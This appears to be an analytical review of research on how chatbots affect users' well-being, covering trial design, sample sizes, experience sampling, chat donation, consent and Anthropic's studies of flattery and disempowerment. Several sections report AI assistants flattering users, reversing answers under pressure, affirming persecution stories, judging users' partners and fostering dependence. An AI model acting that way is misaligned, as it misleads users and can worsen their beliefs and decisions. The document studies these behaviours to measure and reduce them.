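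In the advice groups, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, against 59.5 percent in the hobby group. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had. But the advice groups ended up no better off than the hobby group. On a score that combined all the well-being questionnaires, they were 0.09 below the hobby group immediately after the chat and 0.02 below at the follow-up, with a plausible range at follow-up from 0.07 below to 0.04 above. Everyone in the trial had a conversation with the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether advice was better than no conversation at all.

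People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who ignored it, but people in the hobby group who acted on suggestions about their hobbies reported gains at least as large. Perhaps people who were ready to change something were both more likely to act and more likely to feel better. A developer with only the linked records of advice-takers might have mistakenly rewarded the model for their gains.

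The figure of 75.6 percent also depends on people's own reports. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) observed real decisions about donating money. Participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated no differently whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. Donating money is very different from making a decision about a marriage, but a developer who wants to know what people did with advice can't assume that their reports are accurate.

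To get these results, Luettgau and colleagues asked about depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, social life, work and mood on three occasions, and asked each person 16 further questions about the kind of problem they had chosen. The model received these details in half of the advice groups. People in those groups were somewhat more likely to follow the advice than people in the other advice groups (77.7 against 73.6 percent), and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher (by 0.05). They still did no better than the hobby group, so disclosing intimate details brought them little benefit in this trial.

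Before people agreed to take part, the institute told them that no chat logs would be stored outside its own secured system. It then used language models to grade the logs for the severity of each problem, the stakes of the advice and the amount of flattery. The comparison of well-being did not require this grading.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

One conversation may be too little to change anyone's life, so a second team from the institute and the University of Oxford studied repeated use. The team asked 2,028 UK adults to chat with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

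The researchers varied how strongly the model behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make its replies warmer and more personal, or subtracted to make them colder. They randomly assigned participants to one of five steering strengths, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Ninety percent of those who signed up reached the final session. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

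The friendlier models were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session their advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to them, with more sadness when the week's conversations ended and more inclination to seek AI companionship in future. About 23 percent of all participants came to like their model less while wanting it more. The researchers estimate that friendlier models produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with colder ones.

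None of this measurably improved participants' emotional or social health. The difference between the friendlier and colder models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who argued about policy.

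Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings of single interactions, the usual basis for training, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behavior in the long run. The evidence for this is good and comes from the same people rating the same model repeatedly. A developer could collect such evidence by asking users for ordinary ratings over four weeks, without asking about their health.

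*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer conflict between approval and well-being. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Afterward, users of the flattering version were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent as much time with other people as before. In a separate experiment where 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication, but an approval signal would have favored the version that left users less satisfied with their social contact.

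### How many people a trial needs

Most of the effects on well-being in these trials lie between zero and 0.2 standard deviations. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

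Those are only the people who finished, and trials lose participants at very different rates. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of users of the companion app Character.AI, had the longest gap between questionnaires of the studies in the table below. Researchers questioned 1,182 people and tried to question them again about a year later, but only 439 replied.

| Study | Time to final measurement | Share who finished | Sign-ups needed per group for d = 0.1 |
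|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | 95% | 1,650 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 90% | 1,750 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 80% | 1,960 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 39% | 4,060 |
| *Living with AI Companions* | about 1 year | 37% | 4,230 |

Good pay and a light workload seem to help keep participants. Luettgau's team paid £12 an hour for the first session and offered £18 an hour for the follow-up. Recruiting more people can make up for the lost numbers, but it can't correct the bias if those who are struggling are the ones who leave. A developer who wants to know how people are doing six months after a conversation should probably expect losses closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

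Some of the trials were too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.1. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people per group in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial of personalized relationship advice, to detect a difference of 0.3. A simple comparison of two groups that size would miss a difference of 0.1 more than half the time. Luettgau's team did no formal power calculation, although its sample was large.

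A trial can use fewer people if it collects more data from each of them. Zhao's team had only about 310 people per group but detected a difference of 0.10 in loneliness, because it used up to five surveys per person, including one from before the trial. By a rough calculation, a single comparison of final scores would have needed about three times as many people for the same precision. The team also sent 11 short daily surveys, a method called experience sampling. Collecting less data from each person therefore conflicts with collecting data from fewer people, and data minimization offers no obvious way to choose between them.

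### Harm that an average can hide

The formula's assumption that everybody is affected about equally is inconsistent with OpenAI's logs. Most of the 6,000 power users triggered a given classifier in very few of their conversations, often less than 1 percent. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Use was similarly skewed in the randomized trial. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, but one averaged nearly 28, and the heaviest users had the largest drops in social contact and the largest increases in dependence.

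OpenAI warned that effects on such a small group may not show up in platform-wide averages. Suppose a new version lowers well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for one user in ten and does nothing to the rest. The overall average then falls by only 0.03 standard deviations, which takes about 17,400 people per group to detect. If the developer could identify the vulnerable tenth beforehand, it would need only about 175 of them per group.

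That is a hundredfold reduction, but the developer has to know who those people are. OpenAI found its power users by counting voice messages, which doesn't require knowing what anyone said. But frequent emotional use was rare even among power users, so OpenAI had to run its classifiers on the conversations of thousands of other people to find the few who showed it. Privacy techniques that add random noise to statistics make this search harder, because noise obscures small groups the most.

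The trials are unlikely to fill the gap. Partly for ethical reasons, the UK institute chose to study a single, structured conversation in the general population rather than the intensive or crisis-driven use that has caused the most alarm. By the follow-up, between 6 and 8 percent of participants in each group had crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, or had got markedly worse. The similar rates across groups are reassuring about the advice, but the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

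### Volunteers and platform logs

Phang and colleagues compare the strengths and weaknesses of trials and platform data. Trials are expensive, have fewer participants and may not reflect how people normally use a chatbot. Platform data are plentiful, come from normal use and are free for the company that owns them. The researchers also list the need for informed consent as a drawback of trials, which helps explain why a company might prefer its logs.

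Whether a trial or an analysis of chat logs is more intimate depends on what a person minds. Researchers ask more sensitive questions in trials. Akbulut's team gave participants an intake survey that took a median of 26 minutes and covered demographics, psychological traits, life events and habits. For one group, the team also gave the model summaries of the answers. But participants could skip any question, and they knew that researchers would see what they wrote. The users in OpenAI's logs were talking for their own reasons, not to tell researchers that they were lonely, though automation kept staff from reading their conversations.

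Consent in trials also has limits. Akbulut and colleagues presented their intake survey as an eligibility check and waited until the end to explain the study's purpose in detail. They then offered to delete everything a participant had provided, including the messages. Researchers often have to withhold some details so that people don't just give the expected answers. Offering deletion partly makes up for this, and it works best while the data are still in a research file and nobody has trained a model on them.

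Neither method fairly samples the people a well-being mode is for. Nearly 70 percent of those who finished the OpenAI and MIT trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so few were the sort of people identified from the logs. Zhao's team screened 7,900 people and accepted only regular users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which presumably excluded those who depend on it most. Those people do appear in the logs, but the logs don't measure how their lives are going.

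Any large AI company could afford to evaluate every major release with a two-group trial. If 3,140 people finished the trial and each received $100, the amount OpenAI and MIT paid, the payments would total $314,000, plus the cost of staff and recruitment.

### From testing a model to training one

These trials used outcome data to evaluate finished models. Kirk's team followed about 2,000 people for a month and estimated whether friendlier behavior helped with each outcome. A company could use those estimates to choose which model to release, but training a reward model requires many thousands of judgments about single replies.

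To make the steering vector, which taught the model a single trait, the researchers used 15,896 training examples, each pairing a friendlier reply with a colder one. Language models wrote all the replies, and the researchers already knew which one in each pair was friendlier. The institute's detector for harmful advice required another 6,274 examples rated by professionals. Neither set included data on how anyone's life turned out.

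If the labels had to come from well-being, the developer would give one person reply A and another reply B, then check a month later who was doing better. Suppose the better reply raised well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, as much as two weeks without AI reduced loneliness. Even under this very generous assumption, the person who got the better reply would be doing better only about 53 percent of the time, because people's well-being differs so much for other reasons.

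As a rule of thumb, a label that is right with probability p carries about (2p − 1)² as much information as one that is always right. At 53 percent accuracy, a developer needs roughly 310 such comparisons to replace one clean label. Matching the 15,896 clean examples would take about 5 million comparisons and 10 million follow-ups, or 20 follow-ups for each of the half a million volunteers OpenAI might plausibly find among ChatGPT's users. If a single reply changes well-being by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is more realistic, the developer would need a hundred times as many comparisons and follow-ups.

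A developer could reduce them somewhat by collecting many conversations from each person and by using a reward model, which can pool what it learns from similar replies. But the number of outcomes grows more slowly than the number of conversations. The 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial held 31,857 conversations, or about 32 for each person's final set of scores.

At $100 per person, 10 million follow-ups would cost a billion dollars. A company that wanted to train directly on outcomes would therefore have a strong incentive to stop using paid volunteers and collect the data from its ordinary users, whose conversations it already has.

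## Experience sampling and donated chat histories

Instead of following millions of people, a company that wants outcome data can try to learn more from each volunteer. It can ask the same person short questions many times, a method called experience sampling or ecological momentary assessment. It can also ask people to donate their past conversations. Researchers have tried both methods with chatbot users, and both record much more about each person than a single follow-up survey does.

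### Asking people in the moment

Zhao, Li and colleagues used a typical schedule in *Localized Ecological Momentary Assessment for Mental Health Research in China* (2026). They followed 48 adults, 22 of them with anxiety disorders, for about eight days each. An app sent six questionnaires a day at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., and each expired after 30 minutes. Participants completed 76.6 percent of the questionnaires, with a median delay of four minutes.

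Prompting people at random times stops them from preparing their answers and covers ordinary hours as well as memorable ones. A developer that instead sent a prompt after every chat would learn only how people feel when they have just used the assistant. The questions are usually about the present moment or the past few hours. This short window keeps people from answering at bedtime for the whole day, which would bring back the faulty recall that the method is supposed to avoid. Most of the studies in *Applications of the experience sampling method (ESM) in paediatric healthcare*, a review of research on children's health, asked roughly 10 to 20 questions per prompt.

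Someone who fills in a questionnaire about the past month has to reconstruct it from memory, and may give too much weight to the worst days, the last few days or their mood while answering. Answers about the present moment need almost no memory, but they can't replace a considered judgment about the past, such as whether someone regrets a decision, so a developer would have to ask about that separately.

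People also skip prompts. According to *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, meta-analyses put the average response rate at 75 to 82 percent, but rates in single studies range from 9.8 to 100 percent. Some of the high rates are inflated because studies excluded people who answered too few prompts. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* found that 13 of 48 studies had dropped participants from the analysis, often for this reason.

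Even when the response rate is good, bad days can be underrepresented. Suppose somebody has as many bad days as good ones, and answers 90 percent of prompts on good days but only 60 percent on bad ones. The overall response rate is 75 percent, but only 40 percent of the answers come from bad days.

The questions can also change people. Someone who rates their mood six times a day may start to notice what upsets them, or may get annoyed. A randomized comparison should cancel out much of this effect, because both groups answer the questions, but the result then applies to users who monitor their mood.

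### Two weeks with role-play companions

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to role-play companions, chatbots that stay in character as someone such as a friend, mentor, lover or villain. The researchers recruited 102 adults in Australia who had used such chatbots before and had no serious mental-health condition. Because they couldn't record chats on a commercial platform, they built their own site, with characters modeled on 500 popular ones from Character.AI.

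For seven days, participants chatted for about ten minutes a day and chose an emoji for their mood at login, after five minutes and after ten. Then they stopped for a week. On days 0, 7 and 14, they also completed the PHQ-8, a standard eight-question measure of depression. Each person could earn 40 Australian dollars.

The team ended up with 2,142 mood reports, 306 depression questionnaires and 17,305 exchanges between users and characters. It linked each participant's data under a random number on encrypted university servers. The mood reports come to exactly 21 per person for 102 people. A perfect response rate is unlikely, even with prompts that pop up during a chat, so the team may have counted only those who finished. It doesn't report how many dropped out.

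Deng and colleagues used the first questionnaires to sort participants into four groups. The largest group, of 57 people, was healthy, and a group of 23 scored high on depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood tended to rise during the daily chats in all four groups, though the rise was not significant among the 12 people who were mainly anxious. During the week of chatting, depression scores fell in the two groups that started with more symptoms. In one of those groups, scores rose again after a week without the chatbot, and the team concluded that short-term relief can mask "longer-term deterioration".

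The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The rebound is based on ten people, and the reported test statistic (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.040 in the paper. Both groups also ended the two weeks less depressed than they had started. That improvement may be regression to the mean, because the study had no comparison group. The PHQ-8 normally covers the past two weeks, so the answers on day 14 would have reflected both the week of chatting and the week without it.

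The mood reports have a different weakness as a training signal. When the researchers compared them with the chats, changes in mood seemed to depend mostly on whether users felt they had got what they wanted. One participant's rating fell from 5 to 3 after a character turned down a sexual request. The researchers based this conclusion on selected examples, but if they are right, a mood report during a chat is not a much better training signal than a heart.

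Scanning the chats for moderation flags would have been a poor way to find the people who were struggling, because it would mostly have picked out healthy people acting out fights. The team ran every exchange through OpenAI's moderation filter, and two researchers checked what it flagged. The flags covered 24 percent of the healthy group's exchanges, mostly for violence, and between 6 and 11 percent in the other three groups.

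### Adding a ring

A wearable device can fill some of the gaps left by ignored prompts, because it keeps recording. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a stress-support chatbot that used data from an Oura ring, which tracks sleep, heart rate and activity. Sixty adults from a university community were due to have 13 chats over four weeks and to rate their feelings before and after each one. Thirty of them wore the ring. The other thirty had no ring, and their chatbot used only earlier conversations. Participants received €60 and completed an average of 12.9 chats.

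Perceived stress on a 40-point scale fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The team estimates that the ring group's stress fell by 2.3 points more, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.1 to 4.8).

The groups were also not randomized. Each person's group depended on which flyer they had answered, how many rings were available and how many places were left. The ring group started with somewhat higher stress, so part of its larger fall may be regression to the mean. Because only one group wore rings, the study can't separate the effect of wearing one from the effect of a chatbot that uses the data.

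The ring supplied about 160 measurements per person per day, or roughly 160,000 over more than 1,000 person-days. Feelings improved about as much during chats without this data. People with the ring did find the chatbot more personal, and 44 percent of them praised its tailored responses, compared with 14 percent of the others. But 48 percent also reported problems with tracking, such as runs that the ring logged as swims. The chatbot told one participant who had slept well that their sleep was bad. Another had to explain that a rise in activity came from traveling with a partner.

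The ring therefore added a lot of data, but it was still necessary to ask people what the data meant. Shimgekar and colleagues, whose own chatbot never mentioned body temperature in four weeks of chats, recommend that such chatbots collect only the data they use.

### More people or more answers

With one final answer per person, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Repeated answers reduce that number, because averaging them smooths out good and bad days. Suppose half of the variance in answers comes from lasting differences between people and half from ups and downs within each person. With m answers from everybody, each group needs

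n(m) = 1,570 × (0.5 + 0.5 / m)

people. More answers shrink the term 0.5 / m but do nothing about the lasting differences.

| Answers per person | People per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 2 | 1,180 | 2,350 |
| 4 | 980 | 3,900 |
| 28 | 810 | 22,700 |

Collecting four answers from each person instead of one reduces the number of people needed in each group by almost 600. Going from four to 28 reduces it by only another 170, while the developer collects nearly six times as many answers in total. Each group needs at least about 780 people, however often the developer asks. The real gain from 28 answers is probably even smaller, because answers given close together tend to be similar.

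The balance also depends on the question. Mood changes from hour to hour, so asking repeatedly helps. Life satisfaction is more stable, so repetition helps less. If four fifths of the variance in answers lay between people, asking each person four times instead of once would reduce the number of participants needed by only 15 percent.

A developer can do better by asking some of the questions before the trial begins. With four answers from each person before the trial and four at the follow-up, it can adjust for that person's usual level. In the best case, where nobody's usual level changes in between, each group would need about 350 people and 2,800 answers under the original assumptions, fewer of both than with four answers at the end alone. If usual levels six months apart correlated at 0.8, each group would need about 580 people and 4,600 answers.

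Researchers disagree about how often to prompt participants. *Compliance Trends* reports that studies with fewer prompts or shorter surveys generally got no better response rates. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* found no clear trend either, with rates from 38 to 92 percent in most studies of young people. But *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method*, a meta-analysis on severe mental disorders, linked lower response rates to more prompts per day but not to more days. It suggests prompting less often over a longer period. The review of movement studies also found a higher response rate for once-a-day diaries (91 percent) than for several prompts a day (77 percent).

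A minimal schedule for comparing two versions might therefore be one prompt on each of five days before the change and five more at the follow-up, each with one or two questions. At a response rate of 80 percent, that gives four answered prompts per round. The developer could calculate each person's average for each round and then delete the individual answers and their times, without ever needing the text of a conversation.

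### Changing the assistant from day to day

Most of the participants in the table are needed because people differ from one another in lasting ways. A micro-randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Health researchers use the design for phone apps that, for example, suggest a short walk. Several times a day, the app randomly sends or withholds the suggestion, then records how much the person moves in the next half hour. An assistant could select at random each morning whether to challenge or reassure the user that day, then ask about their mood in the evening.

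Under the same assumptions, with 14 answers per person for each style, about 56 people in total would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1. A trial with two separate groups and 28 answers per person would need about 1,620 people. The smaller number depends on the styles affecting everybody equally and each day's effect being gone by the next morning.

That makes the design good for measuring short-term effects but poor for measuring lasting ones. Suppose a challenging conversation on Monday leads a woman to book a counselor, and she feels better on Thursday, when the assistant happens to be reassuring. Her improvement would be wrongly attributed to the reassurance. Her life satisfaction six months later depends on all the conversations together, so comparing her challenging days with her reassuring days can't show what affected it. The developer could use longer blocks, with a month of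 each style and a gap between them, but some effects, such as a separation from a partner, would outlast the gap.

The design also concentrates the surveillance on just 56 people, each of whom leaves a dated record of their moods, matched to what the assistant did that day.

### What 237 people donated

Chat donation gives researchers conversations that people had for their own reasons. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who used Character.AI. They paid participants $4 for a survey of about ten minutes and another $20 for donating a chat history, which 237 people (21 percent) did.

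Donors installed a browser extension that exported their chats to a file on their own computer. They could choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive passages before uploading the file. They donated 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages, or about 1,960 messages per donor, for roughly one cent per message.

Emotional or social support came up in 80 percent of sessions and romantic role-play in 68 percent. Of the conversations in which users revealed a lot about themselves, 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts and about as many involved substance use.

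To protect donors, the researchers stored the chats on university servers, used a language model on their own server to summarize each session, and published only summaries or paraphrases. They then used GPT-4o to classify the summaries. A summary removes most of the original wording but can still reveal private information. One published example describes a user who treats the chatbot as a therapist and discusses depression and relationship problems.

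The chats did show emotional uses that the survey had not captured. Only 11.8 percent of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 80 percent of donors who said they used them mainly for entertainment had shared at least one chat that involved emotional support.

People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being, as did donors whose chats were more often for companionship. But participants answered the well-being questions only once, so it is unclear from the study whether such chats make people unhappy or unhappy people seek them out. A second questionnaire a few months later would have provided more evidence on this than the nearly half a million messages did.

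### Correcting for who donates

Donors were not typical participants. They had used Character.AI for longer, disclosed more to chatbots and had lower well-being. They were also less intense users, according to the study's table, although the accompanying text has it the other way round. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences with a Heckman selection model, which starts from two equations:

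a person donates if zγ + u > 0
well-being = xβ + e

Here z contains traits that predict donation, and x contains those that predict well-being, including the share of companionship chats. The weights γ and β are estimated from the data, and u and e stand for everything the researchers didn't measure. If unhappy people are keener to share their chats for some unmeasured reason, u and e are correlated and a simple analysis of donors will be biased. The model therefore adds a correction:

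average well-being among donors = xβ + ρσ · φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

The correlation between u and e is ρ, the standard deviation of e is σ, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The fraction is largest for donors who looked unlikely to donate, since they must have had strong unmeasured reasons for donating.

The correction depends on how well its equation models who donates. That equation used length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but left out self-disclosure and intensity of use, although both strongly predicted donation in the team's analysis. The four traits it used also appear in the equation for well-being, so the model has no variable that affects donation alone. The correction therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured factors follow a normal distribution.

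A future study could offer each person a randomly chosen bonus, such as $10 or $40. The size of the bonus would affect who donates but would barely affect people's life satisfaction. The model would still correct only for people who don't donate, not for conversations that donors chose to leave out.

### Consent that participants can revise

Zhang's donors decided once, at the end of a survey, whether to share their chats, and could look through them first. In a study that runs for months, people have to agree before they know what they will reveal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that free-text conversations can go beyond what participants agreed to share. For example, someone who joins a study of stress may mention an affair weeks later.

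One recommendation is dynamic consent, which lets participants change their permissions during the study. A participant could keep answering mood prompts but stop sharing chats, or withdraw a single conversation. Researchers could also ask again before using the data for a new purpose, such as training a model on records collected for evaluation. European law already lets people withdraw their consent, but if withdrawing means leaving the study, many will stay and share more than they want to.

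Revisable consent creates its own privacy risk, because researchers have to keep the key that links conversations to people in order to delete the right ones. They therefore can't destroy the key early, which is one of the best protections they could offer. Revisable consent can also bias the results, because people may be most likely to withdraw conversations from their worst weeks.

### The people in the conversations

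A user's consent doesn't cover the people they talk about. The chats that Zhang's team collected describe neglectful parents, and foster parents who called a user "bad". Participants in the ring study discussed a manager, a father and a partner. Shimgekar's team removed names, places and contact details before analyzing the text, but people who know the family can often still recognize a father without his name.

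Stricter redaction would make the data much less useful. A researcher who deletes everything about a woman's partner, for example, can no longer judge whether it was safe to advise her to stay with him. Asking for his permission would reveal that she had talked about him, which could put her in danger. Not collecting the text at all is safest for both of them, but while this is possible in a trial, it isn't when training a reward model on single replies.

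## Anthropic's study of personal guidance and training without individual outcomes

A developer can avoid training on users' private text by training on invented conversations instead. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, did this in early 2026 to make Claude less flattering when people ask for personal advice. It analyzed a million real conversations to find when Claude gave in to users, then trained new models on artificial conversations of the same kind. Anthropic didn't follow anyone over time or need linked records, but it couldn't tell whether anyone's life went better as a result.

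### Summaries in place of transcripts

For the analysis, Anthropic used a tool that it had built to study conversations without staff reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced the tool under that name, and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each sampled conversation and answers questions that researchers have written, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant pushes back. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
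2. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It turns each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, again with instructions to omit private details.
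5. A model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information.

Staff see only the clusters' counts, titles and descriptions. The woman who asked whether to leave her partner might be counted among several hundred people in a cluster about ending long relationships.

The method is cheap. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, less than half of what OpenAI and MIT paid a single participant in their trial. It is also flexible, because Anthropic can use whatever conversations it holds to study new questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations, which found that 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. This flexibility fits poorly with data minimization, because Anthropic can choose the purpose after it has collected the data.

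Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. However, they measured accuracy only for topics, not for questions about the assistant's behavior or the user's emotions, which matter most for well-being.

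### From real flattery to invented scenarios

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a million conversations from March and April. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27 percent of these, careers for 26 percent, relationships for 12 percent and personal finance for 11 percent.

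Another classifier detected flattery, meaning excessive agreement or praise, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude flattered people in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they produced the most cases of flattery, roughly 1,100 in the sample. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

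Claude flattered people in 18 percent of conversations where they pushed back and 9 percent where they didn't. People also pushed back more often in relationship conversations (21 percent) than in others (15 percent). Anthropic cites these two patterns to explain the high rate of flattery in relationship conversations. But if pushback raises the chance of flattery by nine percentage points, six more conversations with pushback per hundred would raise the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, most of the difference between them and other conversations must have another cause.

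The researchers listed the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and used them to create artificial scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The training label came from these written principles instead of a user's reaction, which the hearts study used, so nobody had to react to the reply or report back later.

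To test the new models, Anthropic used real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered people. Users had shared these through the feedback button, which sends Anthropic the conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers gave each new model part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies, so this makes it harder for them to stop flattering the user.

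In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and also improved in other areas of advice. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model reversed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

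Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between models. To find out, it could train one version with the scenarios and another without them, which would take computing power but no more data about users. The halved rate comes from a deliberately difficult test, so flattery in ordinary relationship conversations may have fallen by more or less than half. Claude models did the grading in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect what they tend to score highly. The team checked a few grades by hand, using conversations that people had given it permission to read.

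### What people did next

The training signal resembles the behavioral markers that Anderson's team proposed and has the same weakness, which is that nobody has yet shown that better scores lead to better lives. Anthropic couldn't show this from the transcripts, because they didn't include how people acted on the advice or what they would have done without it.

Anthropic found that 22 percent of people mentioned another source of support, such as a friend, a professional or a website. Others had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them, a mediocre answer may be better than nothing, but it may leave someone who would otherwise have called a wise friend worse off, and the transcripts of the two conversations could look the same.

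The three-week trial by Ibrahim's team provides some evidence that flattery is harmful. But a flattery score can miss the opposite mistake. An assistant that has learned to doubt one-sided accounts may also doubt a woman whose partner hits her, and a classifier that rewards pushback could score that reply as an improvement.

### High ratings for disempowering conversations

In an earlier, larger Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, and privacy restrictions limited the team to single conversations, they measured mostly the potential for disempowerment.

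In severe cases, Claude affirmed stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", passed judgment on users' partners or wrote complete scripts for romantic messages. The team also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who sent a message and then regretted it. To study users' approval, they ran the same classifiers on a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated.

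| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | above average | above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found | above average | below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | above average | below average |

The first two columns of figures come from the December sample and the last two from the rated conversations. People gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that could disempower them, so training on those ratings could make the problem worse.

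Sharma and colleagues recognize that the low ratings in the last column are partly circular, because expressions of regret were among the signs they looked for, and people who regret something are likely to rate the conversation poorly. It is more worrying that people who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave high ratings, and that most showed no regret. A follow-up question about regret, like those Anderson's team proposes, could also miss these people, because they may still believe what the assistant told them.

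The team also tested a preference model, also called a reward model. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude produce 32 responses to each, and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strictly for high scores made little difference to the share of disempowering responses. Unlike users, who apparently liked such answers, the preference model neither favored nor penalized them.

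All of these rates are approximate. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time. That is good for common categories, but when a category covers fewer than one conversation in a thousand, misjudging even a small share of ordinary chats can distort the count. The team also believes it underestimated how often disempowerment actually happened, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the chat to say so. In its summary of the research, Anthropic suggests interviews, randomized trials, and studying users across conversations instead of one conversation at a time. Following users this way would require the company to recognize the same person from one chat to the next.

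### Adding interviews to usage data

Anthropic proposes to address the gaps in the guidance study by interviewing people after they receive advice. It already has a tool for this, Anthropic Interviewer, which has Claude ask the questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews from one week in December 2025, with participants in 159 countries. At that scale, a company could ask far more people how things turned out than any of the trials did.

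The privacy terms for these interviews have changed. For the December sessions, Anthropic said it could store answers for up to five years, but that its product and research teams would review them without the participant's user ID. It would analyze answers together with identifiable account information only in anonymized form.

For sessions since March 23, 2026, Anthropic may combine a person's answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of their use of Claude. If someone takes part in several studies, it may also analyze their answers together to see how their views change. Employees with a need to know can access the answers and the associated account data. Under a supplemental policy, Anthropic may also use this material to train models and may share it with outside researchers or journalists. In some cases it asks for consent, and in others it relies on legal grounds such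 as scientific research or its own legitimate interests.

With these permissions, Anthropic could connect what someone used Claude for with what they reported months later, which is most of what a linked record requires. Keeping the data "aggregated" also protects people less here than in the guidance study, where each cluster description covers many people. A summary of one person's use still describes that person, however general its wording.

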